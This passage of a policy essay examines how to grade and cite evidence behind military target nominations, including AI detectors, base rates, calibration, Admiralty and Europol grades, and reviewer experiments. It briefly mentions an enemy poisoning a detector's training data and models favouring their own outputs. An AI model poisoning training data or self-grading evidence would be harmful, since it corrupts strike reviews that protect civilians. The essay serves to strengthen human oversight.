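Precision is the share of detections that are correct. It is the figure a reviewer most needs, and it can change greatly while the detector stays the same.

### The effect of how common launchers are

Suppose the detector uses the lower threshold in an area where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles, it marks 90 of the 100 launchers. It also marks 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 detections, or 15%, are launchers. In a military vehicle park where half of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, it marks 4,500 launchers and 250 other vehicles, so 95% of its detections are launchers.

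| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Correct detections, lower threshold | Correct detections, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 89% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |

Under NATO's definitions, a source that has been wrong more often than right gets a D. An officer who knew only the detector's record in the first area would correctly grade it D or E, and one who knew only its record in the vehicle park would correctly grade it B or even A. If the vehicle park grade were kept when the detector was used in an ordinary town, a reviewer would trust detections that were mostly wrong.

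Human sources have the same problem in principle, since an informant's record also depends on how many command posts there are to report. But an informant usually works in one place and notices when something there is out of the ordinary. A drone can film a vehicle park in the morning and a town in the afternoon, with the same program analyzing both sets of footage.

Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, explained computer vision to The Cipher Brief by comparing it to an airport gate that matches a traveller's face to a passport. He said he wished his agency's task were as easy. The gate has a close camera and nearly every traveller really is the person in the passport, while an agency searching satellite images for launchers has neither advantage.

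*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an advocacy organisation, claims that computer vision is mature and that slow adoption is the remaining problem. It calls the technology proven for detecting change over wide areas and for tracking objects such as launchers. The claim needs qualifying because launchers are rarest in wide-area searches. If one vehicle in 1,000 were a launcher, a detector that found 99% of launchers and wrongly marked 1% of other vehicles would be right about only 9% of the vehicles it marked. It would still be very useful for deciding where an analyst should look, because it would cut the search from 1,000 vehicles to about eleven, but its marks would be weak evidence for a strike if nobody checked them.

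### What the score of 0.87 is worth

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 87% of the objects it labels as launchers with a score near 0.87 should be launchers. Engineers check this by grouping test detections with similar scores and counting how many are correct. Many programs fail the check. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern image classifiers tended to give scores higher than their accuracy justified, although a simple adjustment corrected much of the error.

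Even a calibrated score depends on the pictures engineers used to test the algorithm. Suppose half of them showed launchers, and those that scored 0.87 showed 87 launchers for every 13 other vehicles. A score of 0.87 is then 6.7 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. On a street where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds that item 3 is a launcher are 6.7 to 99, a probability of 6%. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the probability is 43%. Even on the test, a detection that scored 0.87 was less likely than average to be a launcher, because 95% of all detections were launchers.

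In the earlier calculation, with a fully calibrated 87%, the launcher raised the chance that the building was a command post from 25% to 38%. With 6%, the launcher raises that chance only to 26%, and the reviewer could ignore item 3 without losing much.

Somebody therefore has to estimate how common launchers are near the building. An intercept placed a rocket commander's phone at the address, so an officer might reasonably assume launchers are more common there. If he does, the fusion software must not count the intercept again as separate evidence.

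### Changed conditions, decoys and new versions

A detector's error rates also change with the images it is given. Suppose engineers trained and tested it on summer video of open country, and in a snowy town it finds only 60% of launchers and wrongly marks 15% of other vehicles as launchers. Where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the share of its detections that are correct falls from 67% to 31%. Its confidence scores may not fall to match. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that scores became less well calibrated as test data moved further from the training data, and that good calibration on ordinary test data did not ensure good calibration on altered data.

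An enemy can deliberately change the conditions. Suppose an area has ten launchers and 90 other vehicles, and the enemy adds 20 inflatable decoys, which the detector marks as often as it marks real launchers. On average it marks nine launchers, 18 decoys and four or five other vehicles, so only 29% of its detections are correct. Its test record would not show this unless the test included decoys. An informant may also mistake a decoy for a launcher, but he might mention that it had not moved for a week or that nobody was guarding it. A detector trained only to recognise shapes in single frames cannot use clues like these.

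An informant's habits and access usually change gradually, but a software update can replace a detector overnight. The old version's record then no longer applies, because a version that is better on average may be worse at recognising one type of vehicle. Under the Admiralty code, the new version would start with an F because nobody has used it. Engineers can soon replace the F by running the new version on the pictures they used to test the old one. They have to keep those pictures out of the training data, or the new version will do well on the test because it was trained on them.

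### Trackers and language models

A tracker follows one vehicle through a video, so its most serious error is to switch to a different vehicle after two pass close to each other. Suppose it stays on the right vehicle 99% of the time at each such crossing. It deserves a high grade after one crossing, but after 50 the chance that it is still following the original vehicle is about 60%, if the errors are independent. In the invented nomination, a track that connects a launcher to the building would need the number of crossings listed beside it, because a letter grade for the tracker as a whole would not reflect that number.

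Language models are harder to grade because they do many different things. A model that summarises the human source's report is closer to an interpreter than to an informant. The informant is still the source, but the summary may have changed what he reported, for example by dropping the shopkeeper. A test team could count how many of 200 summaries add a claim or omit a warning. The result would be weak evidence of how well the same model translates or answers questions about radar.

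When a model answers from its training alone, a reviewer often has no document to open. An analyst can treat the answer as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere. Citing it as support for a nomination would add a claim of unknown origin to the evidence, and that claim might come from public reports already in the record.

### Citing AI under ICS 206-01

The most specific US rules on this subject are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, the December 2024 supplement to ICD 206. Pangea Research, which quotes the standard, notes that the 2017 version did not mention AI. The new version uses federal law's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Both a program that labels vehicles and a chatbot fit that definition. Federal News Network reports that ODNI covered both classification models and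 generative AI, and acknowledged that new technologies may not fit its categories.

Analysts who use an AI tool have to give enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust its output. The checklist in Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01* covers the tool's name, performance measures such as precision and recall, the origin of the training data, and the model version with its relevant settings. For a detector, Pangea Research adds the threshold the analyst used. For a generative model, the important settings include the prompt and any standing instructions, because changing either can produce a different summary.

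ODNI's adviser on open-source intelligence, Chris Rasmussen, told GovCIO Media & Research that analysts could cite AI scores and judgments, and how the system reached them, "with the right specs underneath them". This would be much better than giving only a score such as 0.87, but it could still mislead, because precision depends on how common the target is. A citation could correctly give a detector's precision as 95%, based on a test in which half the vehicles were launchers. A reader would naturally apply that figure to a town where launchers were much rarer and the precision was only 15%. A citation that gives precision should also give the mix of vehicles in the test, or the false-positive rate, so that readers can work out the precision for their own area.

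The standard's generative AI example, reproduced in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, has a different weakness. Its source descriptor names an invented platform and quotes the prompt, which asked for a formal report on Beijing with citations from a magazine. The descriptor shows how an analyst produced the text, but not whether anyone checked that the citations were real.

When a commercial provider did not create the data it sells, the citation should identify who owns or created the original, where it is hosted, and what anyone changed or added. For a database entry like item 4, the citation could reveal that a company's own detector had labelled the building "military". The standard also keeps ICD 206's one-year minimum for preserving sources that may disappear. For AI, a saved copy of the output may not be enough, because repeating the result would require the same version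 of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

The standard covers public information, commercial information and intelligence derived from them. A military drone's video is none of these, so item 3 probably falls outside the standard. A detection in a purchased satellite image would be covered if an intelligence agency used it in a covered product. The standard, ICD 206 and ODNI's policy on managing AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, all govern intelligence agencies. A military command could still adopt the same fields for its own software, and ODNI made the standard unclassified partly so that others could use it.

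### A citation for item 3

With invented details, and with the test's mix of vehicles added, a citation for the launcher detection might read:

> **Original source:** Drone video clip DV-2291, frame 1,108, 16 March, 17:42, Secret. **Program:** Vehicle detector, version 4.2, threshold 0.50. **Output:** "Launcher vehicle", score 0.87. **Training data:** Drone video of open country in summer daylight. **Test record:** On 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles, version 4.2 found 90% of the launchers and wrongly marked 5% of the other vehicles as launchers. Engineers calibrated the score on a separate set with the same mix. **Descriptor:** The clip shows a town street at dusk, and nobody has tested the program in those conditions. If one vehicle in 100 on this street is a launcher, and the program works as well there as in the test, a detection with this score is right about 6%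 of the time. Enemy units have used decoys in this province. No analyst has checked the clip.

Software could fill in everything before the descriptor if the engineers who tested version 4.2 had stored their results where the targeting system could access them. The software could also report that no analyst had opened the clip. A person would have to supply the estimate of one vehicle in 100 and know about the decoys.

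The frame number may be the most useful part of the citation, because a reviewer could open the clip and look at the vehicle himself in a few seconds, less time than he would need to read the full citation. The error rates matter most when the picture is too poor for him to tell what the vehicle is, but then the detector was probably working in much worse conditions than those of its test.

### Treating a model like a human source

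Pangea Research argues that analysts should treat AI as they would a human source. The model's training data corresponds to an informant's access, its accuracy to his reliability, and its known biases and failures to his limitations. The comparison is useful because intelligence officers already know to ask how a source could know something and how often he has been right. Many people who would accept a number from a computer would also question the same claim from a stranger. Finally, the comparison discourages staff from treating a detection as raw data.

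An officer who knows that an informant wants money, or revenge on a neighbour, can predict which of his reports to doubt. The officer can't assess a detector this way because it has no motives, but the people around it do. A company that sells a detector has reason to test it on easy pictures, and an enemy who could add pictures to the training data might train it to miss his launchers. A descriptor should therefore include who ran the test.

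A detector can also repeat one error many times in a day. If the shopkeeper mistakes a block of flats for a headquarters, the mistake affects one building, but a detector that mistakes crane trucks for launchers will do so wherever there are building sites, and a day's 5,000 nominations could include hundreds of copies of that error. An informant's record of three correct reports in four suggests that perhaps one report in four is false. A detector with the same record may be right almost every time about some vehicles and wrong almost every time about others, so its average accuracy doesn't describe either group.

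Repeated errors are easier to trace. Once an analyst notices that version 4.2 wrongly marks crane trucks as targets, staff can search the lineage records for every nomination that used that version and check them all. They can then correct the program and test whether the fault is gone. Officers have no similar way to find all of a careless informant's mistakes.

An officer can question an informant, who may admit that he was guessing. A detector has to choose among the classes it has learned, so it may label an unfamiliar farm machine "launcher vehicle" because no other label fits better. Engineers can run the detector again on a brighter or cropped version of the picture to see whether the label changes. A language model will explain its answer on request, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer.

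### Labels on machine-made intelligence

NGA has gone further than citations by labelling whole products. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency was routinely using AI to generate intelligence products and had adopted a template for those that no human had touched. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* quotes him as calling it a "living, breathing template". He told Breaking Defense that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know when no human had touched a product so that they could assess it and perhaps ask more questions.

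NGA declined to publish the template or its full wording. According to Breaking Defense, the label gives the type and level of AI involvement. This is better than a single label for all products, because a map that software translated from another language needs a different check from a map on which software found the launchers. An NGA spokesperson, quoted in the copy of the article on the blog Station HYPO, said that software writes each annotation from information in the product itself. Nobody has to remember to add the annotation, but it will repeat any mistake in that information. NGA has not said whether the labels include error rates.

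A reviewer could also read too much into a label's absence. If an analyst glances at item 3 and clicks "accept", a human has handled it, but the evidence is no better. It is more useful to distinguish detections that somebody compared with the video from those that somebody merely passed on. The label, like an endnote, is also lost if targeting software extracts only the launcher's coordinates from an NGA product.

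### Software that assigns the grades

Officers leave many reports ungraded, so software that could assign Admiralty grades would help. A program could calculate the letter from a source's past reports if somebody had recorded which ones proved true. Human graders need most help with the number, and to assign it a program could search far more earlier reports than an officer has time to read.

An agreement figure should be compared with the score of a program that ignores the reports. In the Army's 1968 exercise, 74% of the grades were B2, so a program that gave every report B2 would have agreed with the officers 74% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and that program would score zero on it. Officers also make mistakes, so a fairer test would use reports whose correct grades are known. The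 program's results could then be compared with those of the officers in Baker and Mace's study, who scored about 86% on the letter and 50% on the number.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) compared credibility ratings of news sites by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta with those of human experts. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with each other, with an average of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50.

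These results suggest that when three models all give a source a B, their agreement is closer to one opinion than three, since models can share mistakes as well as knowledge. The larger models more often gave no rating because they lacked information, which corresponds to an F, while the smaller ones made more errors. Telling a model to adopt a party's political outlook changed its ratings in that party's favour. The record therefore needs to include the prompt that produced a language model's grade, just as it needs to include the name of an officer who assigns one.

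News sites are also easier to rate than informants, because the models' training data probably included many of the sites and discussions of them. For the human source behind item 1, the models would have only his file to go on, and if it did not mention the shopkeeper, they could not lower the report's grade on that basis.

### Systems that grade their own evidence

The most dangerous arrangement is a system that grades its own evidence. Suppose a detector finds a launcher, and a rule in the same software gives any detection above 0.80 a B for reliability. The B only restates the score, but a reviewer who sees "0.87, B" may think someone has assessed the detector separately. The software might also give a 2 for credibility because the detection fits the existing picture. If that picture includes the launcher because the same program marked it in the previous frame, the program is only agreeing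 with its own earlier output. A fusion formula that used the B2 grade to increase the item's weight would then raise the nomination's score without any new information.

A second program trained on the same pictures would not solve this, because it could share the first one's mistakes. Language models have a related fault. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own summaries higher than those written by people or other models, and that training a model to recognise its own text strengthened this tendency.

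Human checks can also become circular if the software decides what people see. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports Rear Admiral Michael Baker's June 2026 account of how his agency handles images. Computer vision runs first and helps analysts decide which images to look at, and the agency then feeds their observations back into its AI systems. Expert corrections should improve the models. But if analysts look only at images in which the detector found something, they can count its false detections but will never see the launchers it missed, so its recall would appear perfect. An analyst who has already seen a box labelled "launcher" may also be more likely to see a launcher, and that agreement would then go back into training as the correct answer.

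To measure the misses, analysts have to examine a random sample of what the detector did not mark, without seeing its output. This is slow. In the area where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the detector leaves 9,415 of the 10,000 vehicles unmarked, and ten of those are launchers. An analyst would have to examine about 940 of them, on average, to find one launcher.

Software can safely record facts about its own operation, such as the version, threshold, time and frame, because anyone with the log and the clip can check them. Its error rates should come from testers who neither built it nor benefit from its results, and who know the correct answer for every test picture.

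## An evidence record for each nomination

Cybersecurity teams already attach Admiralty grades to individual pieces of evidence, and their software shares and merges them in bulk. European police forces must also grade the information they send to Europol, the EU's police agency. Both practices help show whether a grade can survive automated handling, as it would have to in an evidence record for a target nomination.

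### Grades in cyber threat platforms

A threat intelligence platform stores warnings about hackers, including the network addresses, files and websites they use. MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging such warnings, has the simplest method of recording grades. Its *Admiralty Scale* provides one machine-readable tag for source reliability and another for information credibility, so software can sort by either. When two organisations report the same address, MISP links their reports instead of merging them, and each report keeps its own tags. The tags cannot record who chose a grade or why.

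Many platforms exchange data in a common format called STIX. Under OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a record's creator can rate their confidence that it is correct from 0 to 100. Only the creator may revise the record, so anyone else who wants to change it must issue a new one, and should link it to the original with the label "derived-from". If the partner service in the invented nomination had added this link, a program could have spotted the copy. The creator can also revoke a record permanently, but the standard does not specify what other platforms should do with revoked data. A withdrawn report could therefore stay in use, as the Iraqi fabricator's did in 2002.

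Converting grades to numbers causes further problems. A participant in an OASIS Open (2016) mailing-list discussion warned that one tool might store "high" confidence as 100 and another might display that 100 as a 1 on the Admiralty scale, even though no other source had confirmed the information. Conversion can also erase distinctions between grades. The table shows the numbers that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) gives to credibility grades, and the bands that EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* assigns to such numbers when the company's platform receives them.

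| Credibility grade | CISA's number | EclecticIQ's band |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 90 | High |
| Probably true | 70 | High |
| Possibly true | 50 | Medium |
| Doubtfully true | 30 | Medium |
| Improbable | 10 | Low |

After both conversions, an analyst who saw only the band could not tell a doubtful report from a possibly true one, or a probably true report from a confirmed one.

Filigran's OpenCTI platform has separate fields for the two judgments. According to OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence*, users give a reliability letter to an author, often a whole organisation, and a confidence level to each item. A user who receives a report through an intermediary can also grade its original author. One optional confidence scale records how the author came to know something, with the values "told", "induced", "deduced" and "witnessed". The human source's report would be marked "told" because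 he was repeating the shopkeeper, which his C3 grade does not show.

STIX has no standard field for source reliability, so OpenCTI keeps the letter in a custom field. The security company dogesec points out that this works inside one platform but makes the data harder to move to others.

Merging records is a bigger threat to the grades. Under the rule in an older edition of OpenCTI's *Deduplication*, if a new record matched an existing one and had equal or higher confidence, its details replaced the old ones and the stored confidence rose to match. Suppose an analyst had entered the building in the invented nomination as a block of flats, with a confidence of 60, and a feed then described it as a command post, with a confidence of 70. The merged entry would read "command post, 70", and those two fields would not show that the analyst had identified the building differently.

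Filigran's *Breaking change* acknowledges a related problem, that a feed could rate its own data 100 and overwrite records that the platform's owner valued highly. Filigran responded by capping the confidence of each user and feed. In its example, a fictional firm sets the cap at 100 for its senior analysts and 50 for outside feeds by default. The cap limits how highly a feed can rate its own data, but one version of a record still replaces the other.

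The current edition of OpenCTI's *Deduplication* still aims to move each entry towards the highest confidence. If neither the new record nor the existing one has a confidence level, OpenCTI replaces the missing judgment with the highest level the sender can give. A user reported the opposite fault on GitHub, in which all imported sightings became "5 - Improbable" regardless of their original level. OpenCTI also merges two records of the same relationship, such as a hacker group using a particular website, if their dates are within 30 days. This stops a repeated report from looking like a second one, but it merges independent reports too.

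When two services give different verdicts on an address, Cortex, a security product from Palo Alto Networks, uses the verdict from the service with the better grade on a scale from A to F. A firewall needs a single verdict because it has to block the address or let it through, but a target reviewer also needs to know that the two services disagreed.

CISA's program assigns the grades itself. If an address is on a list of known harmless ones, the program grades a warning about it "improbable". If the address is not on the list but has appeared on the organisation's own networks, the warning is "confirmed". Otherwise it is "probably true" if an analyst has verified it before, "possibly true" if another source reports it, and "doubtfully true" if none does.

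The program ignores the submitter's reputation, so the judgment of the information stays separate from the judgment of the source. CISA also publishes its opinion beside the submitter's own confidence value. A copied report can do limited damage because a second source can raise the rating only to "possibly true". The check against an organisation's own networks is weaker, since a harmless address that is missing from the list of harmless addresses can turn up there too. By the same reasoning, the commander's phone would confirm that the building is a command post.

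### Blocking an address and attacking a building

Handling cyber-security warnings and handling target nominations both involve many feeds, repeated reports and too little time. Internet addresses also change hands, as buildings do, so an old warning can harm an innocent new user. For *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) interviewed eight experts and had a panel anonymously rank proposed practices. They found no established way to express confidence in a warning, although nearly everyone they consulted wanted a standard one. One practice with strong support was to act first on reports from a list of trusted organisations, which amounts to sorting by the Admiralty letter.

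A security team that blocks the wrong network address can unblock it in minutes, and customers will often complain if it does not, but a commander cannot undo a strike and may never learn what the building was for.

If letting a hacker in is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless address, the team should block any address with more than about a 5% chance of being malicious. If attacking a block of flats is 20 times as bad as leaving a command post alone, the reviewer should approve an attack only when the chance that the target is a command post is above about 95%. The ratios are invented, and the law of war imposes duties that no ratio can replace, but they show why a grade that is good enough for a firewall may be useless for a strike. The platforms are good evidence that software can store and share grades, but much weaker evidence that the grades are accurate enough for targeting.

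### Europol's grades

*Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), which governs Europol, requires member states to grade the information they provide, as far as possible. Statewatch's *EU law enforcement information exchange guidelines* reproduces the four codes for sources. An A source is beyond doubt or has always proved reliable, a B source has proved reliable in most instances, and a C source has proved unreliable in most instances. An X source cannot be assessed.

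Article 29 of the regulation also has four codes for accuracy, which depend mainly on how the source knows the information. A 1 means that its accuracy is not in doubt. A 2 means that the source knows it personally but the official passing it on does not. A 3 means that the source does not know it personally but other recorded information corroborates it. A 4 means that the source does not know it personally and nothing corroborates it.

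The human source in the invented nomination has been right three times out of four and was repeating a shopkeeper's story. His report would be graded C3 under the Admiralty code but B4 at Europol, unless the police had independent corroboration. If a program copied "C3" from the Admiralty system into Europol's, the record would wrongly describe a fairly reliable source as mostly unreliable and an uncorroborated story as corroborated. Every grade in a record therefore needs the name of its scale.

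If Europol concludes that a member state's grade is wrong, it must seek that state's agreement and may not change the grade without it, so a state can refuse to correct a bad grade. A record for target nominations could avoid this deadlock by keeping both the original grade and the proposed correction, and naming who assigned each. If a report arrives ungraded and Europol and the state cannot agree on a grade, Europol assigns X4, the most cautious pair, which is a better default than the sender's maximum.

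The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal the 2016 regulation, and the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* describes a complete replacement with stronger data-processing powers. With those powers, keeping the grades would matter more, because more information would reach users through software.

### The completed record

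The table lists what staff could know about the invented nomination. The dates and serial numbers are also invented. All letter and digit grades use NATO's 2003 wording of the Admiralty code.

| Item and origin | Date | Source grade | Information grade | Descriptor | Dependence on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human source's report HR-0417 | 14 March; date of the shopkeeper's observation unknown | C | 3 | Right in three of four earlier reports; fourth unchecked. Has not been inside. Heard the claim from a shopkeeper of unknown reliability. | Possible origin of items 4 and 5 |
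| 2. Intercept SI-2206 | 15 March, 21:10 | B | 2 | Places the commander's phone at the building. The equipment sometimes picks the building next door. | Separate collection, but a family home would explain both this and item 1 |
| 3. Drone clip DV-2291, frame 1,108; vehicle detector 4.2 | 16 March, 17:42 | None; test record instead | None until an analyst opens the clip | "Launcher vehicle", score 0.87. Right about 6% of the time if one vehicle in 100 here is a launcher. No tests in towns at dusk. | Separate sensor |
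| 4. Facility record 20931 | None | F | 6 | Lists the building as in military use. An analyst looked for the original source and found none. | May come from item 1 |
| 5. Partner service's report PR-088 | 17 March | B | 3 | Good record as a service. Has not disclosed where it got the claim. | Treat as a copy of item 1 unless the partner confirms a source of its own |

The rest of the record covers the nomination as a whole:

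> The building is likely a command post (about 65%, though anything from 45% to 80% would be unsurprising). It is unlikely (about 30%) to be a block of flats where the commander's family lives. Confidence is low because one report from somebody who had been inside could overturn this judgment. Only items 1, 4 and 5 concern the building's use, and all three may go back to one shopkeeper. Without item 1, nothing with a known origin supports the claim. Items 2 and 3 are compatible with either explanation. No families have been reported in the building, but nobody has looked for them. The intercept dates from the evening, when the commander might have been at home. The next step is to film the entrance between 07:00 and 09:00 and ask the partner whether it has its own source.

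The estimate of 65% depends mainly on how strongly the shopkeeper's story supports a command post. Suppose that, on the phone evidence alone, the two main explanations are a command post and the commander's home, and they are equally likely. If the shopkeeper is twice as likely to talk of a headquarters when there is one as when officers are only visiting a colleague, the chance of a command post is two in three. If he would tell the same story in either case, the chance stays at one in two.

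### The argument for requiring records

The case for making commands produce such a record has four premises:

1. A nomination is a judgment that rests on items of unequal quality.
2. Graded and cited items show that inequality to a reviewer.
3. The grades can stay attached to the items through automated fusion.
4. A reviewer who has them decides better than one who sees only a score.

The claim about unequal quality clearly holds for the building. It holds less well for a launcher that a drone is filming in the open, where one clear video may be nearly all the evidence. The record for that nomination would have one row and take little time to write, so the exception is a weak objection to a general rule. A commander also cannot watch the building himself. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as decision-makers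 delegating their senses and their sense-making. Decision-makers therefore have reason to ask how the people and machines they rely on came to know something.

Grades alone would not reliably show the inequality, because officers may give a B2 to most of the reports they grade, as they did in the Army's 1968 exercise, and a copy can get a better letter than the original. Kantor and colleagues also describe an organisation that receives two reports of the same threat, each with "middle" confidence. The pair should lower the reader's concern if both senders first thought the threat was serious and then became less sure, but raise it if both first dismissed the threat and then had second thoughts, though the grades are the same in both cases. Kantor and colleagues recommend marking every report as either initial or a descendant of an earlier one, which would at least identify the copies. The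 second premise is therefore true of grades with descriptors and a column for dependence, but doubtful for grades alone.

The cyber platforms and the lineage models support the claim that grades can be preserved through fusion if the software keeps them in fields that a merge cannot overwrite. *0033 ADR confidence scoring*, a design note for a small software project, for example, stores the Admiralty pair and a number separately, and the analyst sets the number by hand because organisations convert the pair in different ways. The claim is weakest for trained fusion networks, where a program cannot always show which items affected the result.

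### Experiments on reviewers

The claim that reviewers decide better with the evidence is the hardest to establish, and the experiments point in different directions.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser varied the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change an estimate. Each had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In earlier experiments, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that professionals who saw probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering more information, than those who saw them as words. A target reviewer with weak evidence should behave the same way. The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical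 and had no correct answers, so the results show that professionals respond to such information but not whether it improves their choices.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a flight simulator with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the program was overall, while the other half also saw its changing confidence in each case. The pilots with case-by-case information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. The comparison resembles the choice between one grade for a detector and a descriptor for each detection, and the result favours the descriptor.

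Showing uncertainty can also make people more suspicious. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014) tested 22 experienced air traffic operators. Those shown the uncertainty in the data needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, but they also labelled more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. They may have been preparing for the worst case. This can be prudent with an approaching aircraft, since a "suspect" label may only lead to closer watching. But a target reviewer who reasoned the same way might approve an attack because the building could be a command post. The record should therefore put the possibility of a family home next to the possibility of a command post, so that the reviewer considers both worst cases.

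Some experiments have found little or no benefit from showing people a model's confidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to rely on it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. A likely reason is that they knew little that the model did not. A reviewer who can open the drone clip or call the collector can add more, but a reviewer with only the record and a few minutes may have as little to add as these participants did.

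People can also ignore good evidence in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with a mostly reliable automated aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, instruments on the same screen contradicted it, and the students knew that the instruments were accurate. They still followed the aid about 65% of the time. People could also ignore an evidence record beside a large "87%", which is a reason to leave the score off the first screen or put it in the row for the launcher.

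The most relevant experiment on citations used language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on its wrong answers. If this carries over to targeting, a paragraph explaining why the building is a command post could increase reliance on a wrong nomination, while a link to HR-0417 would reduce it.

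None of these experiments compared targeters who had a full record with targeters who had only a score. A command could run that trial using old nominations whose correct answers are known, with the same time limit for both groups and deliberate faults such as copied reports and undated entries. Suppose reviewers with only a score wrongly approve 30% of weak nominations, and reviewers with a full record wrongly approve 20%. The trial would need about 290 decisions on weak nominations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each reviewer made several decisions. It should also include strong nominations, because a record that made reviewers reject everything would reduce wrong approvals too.

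No one has run such a trial, so the fourth premise is plausible but unproven. The argument does not depend on it entirely, because a record has other benefits even if it does not improve the reviewer's decision. Staff can use it to find every nomination that relied on a withdrawn report, and investigators can use it to learn what the reviewer could have known.

### Time and volume

One objection is that nobody has time to write these records. If each record needed 20 minutes of a person's work, the 5,000 nominations a day that Maven can reportedly produce would require about 140 people on twelve-hour shifts. The Cipher Brief piece *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes the underlying mismatch, in which software finds correlations in seconds but checking the sourcing can take hours or days.

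The requirement would take far fewer staff if it applied only to nominated targets that somebody intends to attack. The campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, which would need about ten people. Software could still use scores to decide which nominations staff should work on first, as long as it could not use them to approve a nomination.

Adding ten people does not remove the delay for each nomination, and a launcher may drive away in 20 minutes. For such targets, the record could consist of the video, its time and one analyst's confirmation. A building has usually been there for years, so if its record is not ready, waiting for the morning film seldom does much harm unless the occupants are about to attack or leave.

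### Secrecy and false precision

Intelligence services may refuse to put source descriptors on a screen that many people can see. ICD 206 allows less classified versions, and most of the columns reveal little. Dependence is the most sensitive column. If all of one informant's reports had the same code, an enemy who obtained several records could work out who had been in all the places they cover. The software could use a new random code in each nomination and keep the key on a more secure system that checks for repeated sources. The police guidelines that Statewatch reproduces have a separate handling code for information that nobody may pass on without the provider's permission, so the same item can have both a grade and a restriction.

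The secrecy objection is harder to answer when a partner will not reveal whether its source is its own. Giving the partner's report little or no weight will sometimes mean discounting a good independent source, but that does less harm than counting the same story twice.

Letters and percentages can also make guesses look like measurements. A policy expert told Kantor and colleagues that rating schemes based on one analyst's opinion create "a false sense of precision". Kantor and colleagues also thought that applying formal methods of reasoning to such ratings would be "good mathematics chasing inadequate data". They have a point, and the 65% estimate for the building is only an informed guess.

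But the existing display already shows a precise number, with less evidence to support it. The record can reduce the problem by not converting the letter grades to numbers, giving a range with each probability, and naming the person who made the estimate. Removing the numbers would bring back words like "likely", which readers interpret in widely different ways. The objection is strongest against software that multiplies the grades, which the record does not require.

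### Inflated grades

If a nomination needs good grades to pass, people will inflate its grades. Commanders in a hurry to build target lists reportedly overrode warnings about old data before the Minab strike, and a C3 grade would be easier to override than a warning if an officer could change it to a B2. OpenCTI's merging rule creates a similar temptation, because a provider's data are more likely to be adopted if the provider rates them highly.

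A command can weaken the incentive to inflate grades. It can avoid setting a pass mark, so that a C3 nomination goes forward with its weakness visible. The officer who collected a report can grade it before anyone knows which nomination it will support, and the system can record every later change and who made it. Staff could also regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades; at 340 targets a day, a 5% sample would be 17 nominations. If the share of B2s rose after the requirement began but the blind graders still gave C3s, the command would know that its officers were inflating grades.

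Two graders often disagree in good faith, as Baker and Mace found for the number grade. The audit could therefore detect a trend across hundreds of grades but could seldom prove that a particular officer had cheated. Commanders who want more targets could also ignore the audit's results, and no form of record can prevent that.

### Records that only look rigorous

A completed form can make a weak nomination look well founded. A 2026 piece in The Cipher Brief warns that analytic standards can become a "performative" exercise, and Marcoci's raters had already complained that some reports earned marks for their headings. Language models make this worse because they can fill in every heading with fluent official prose within seconds.

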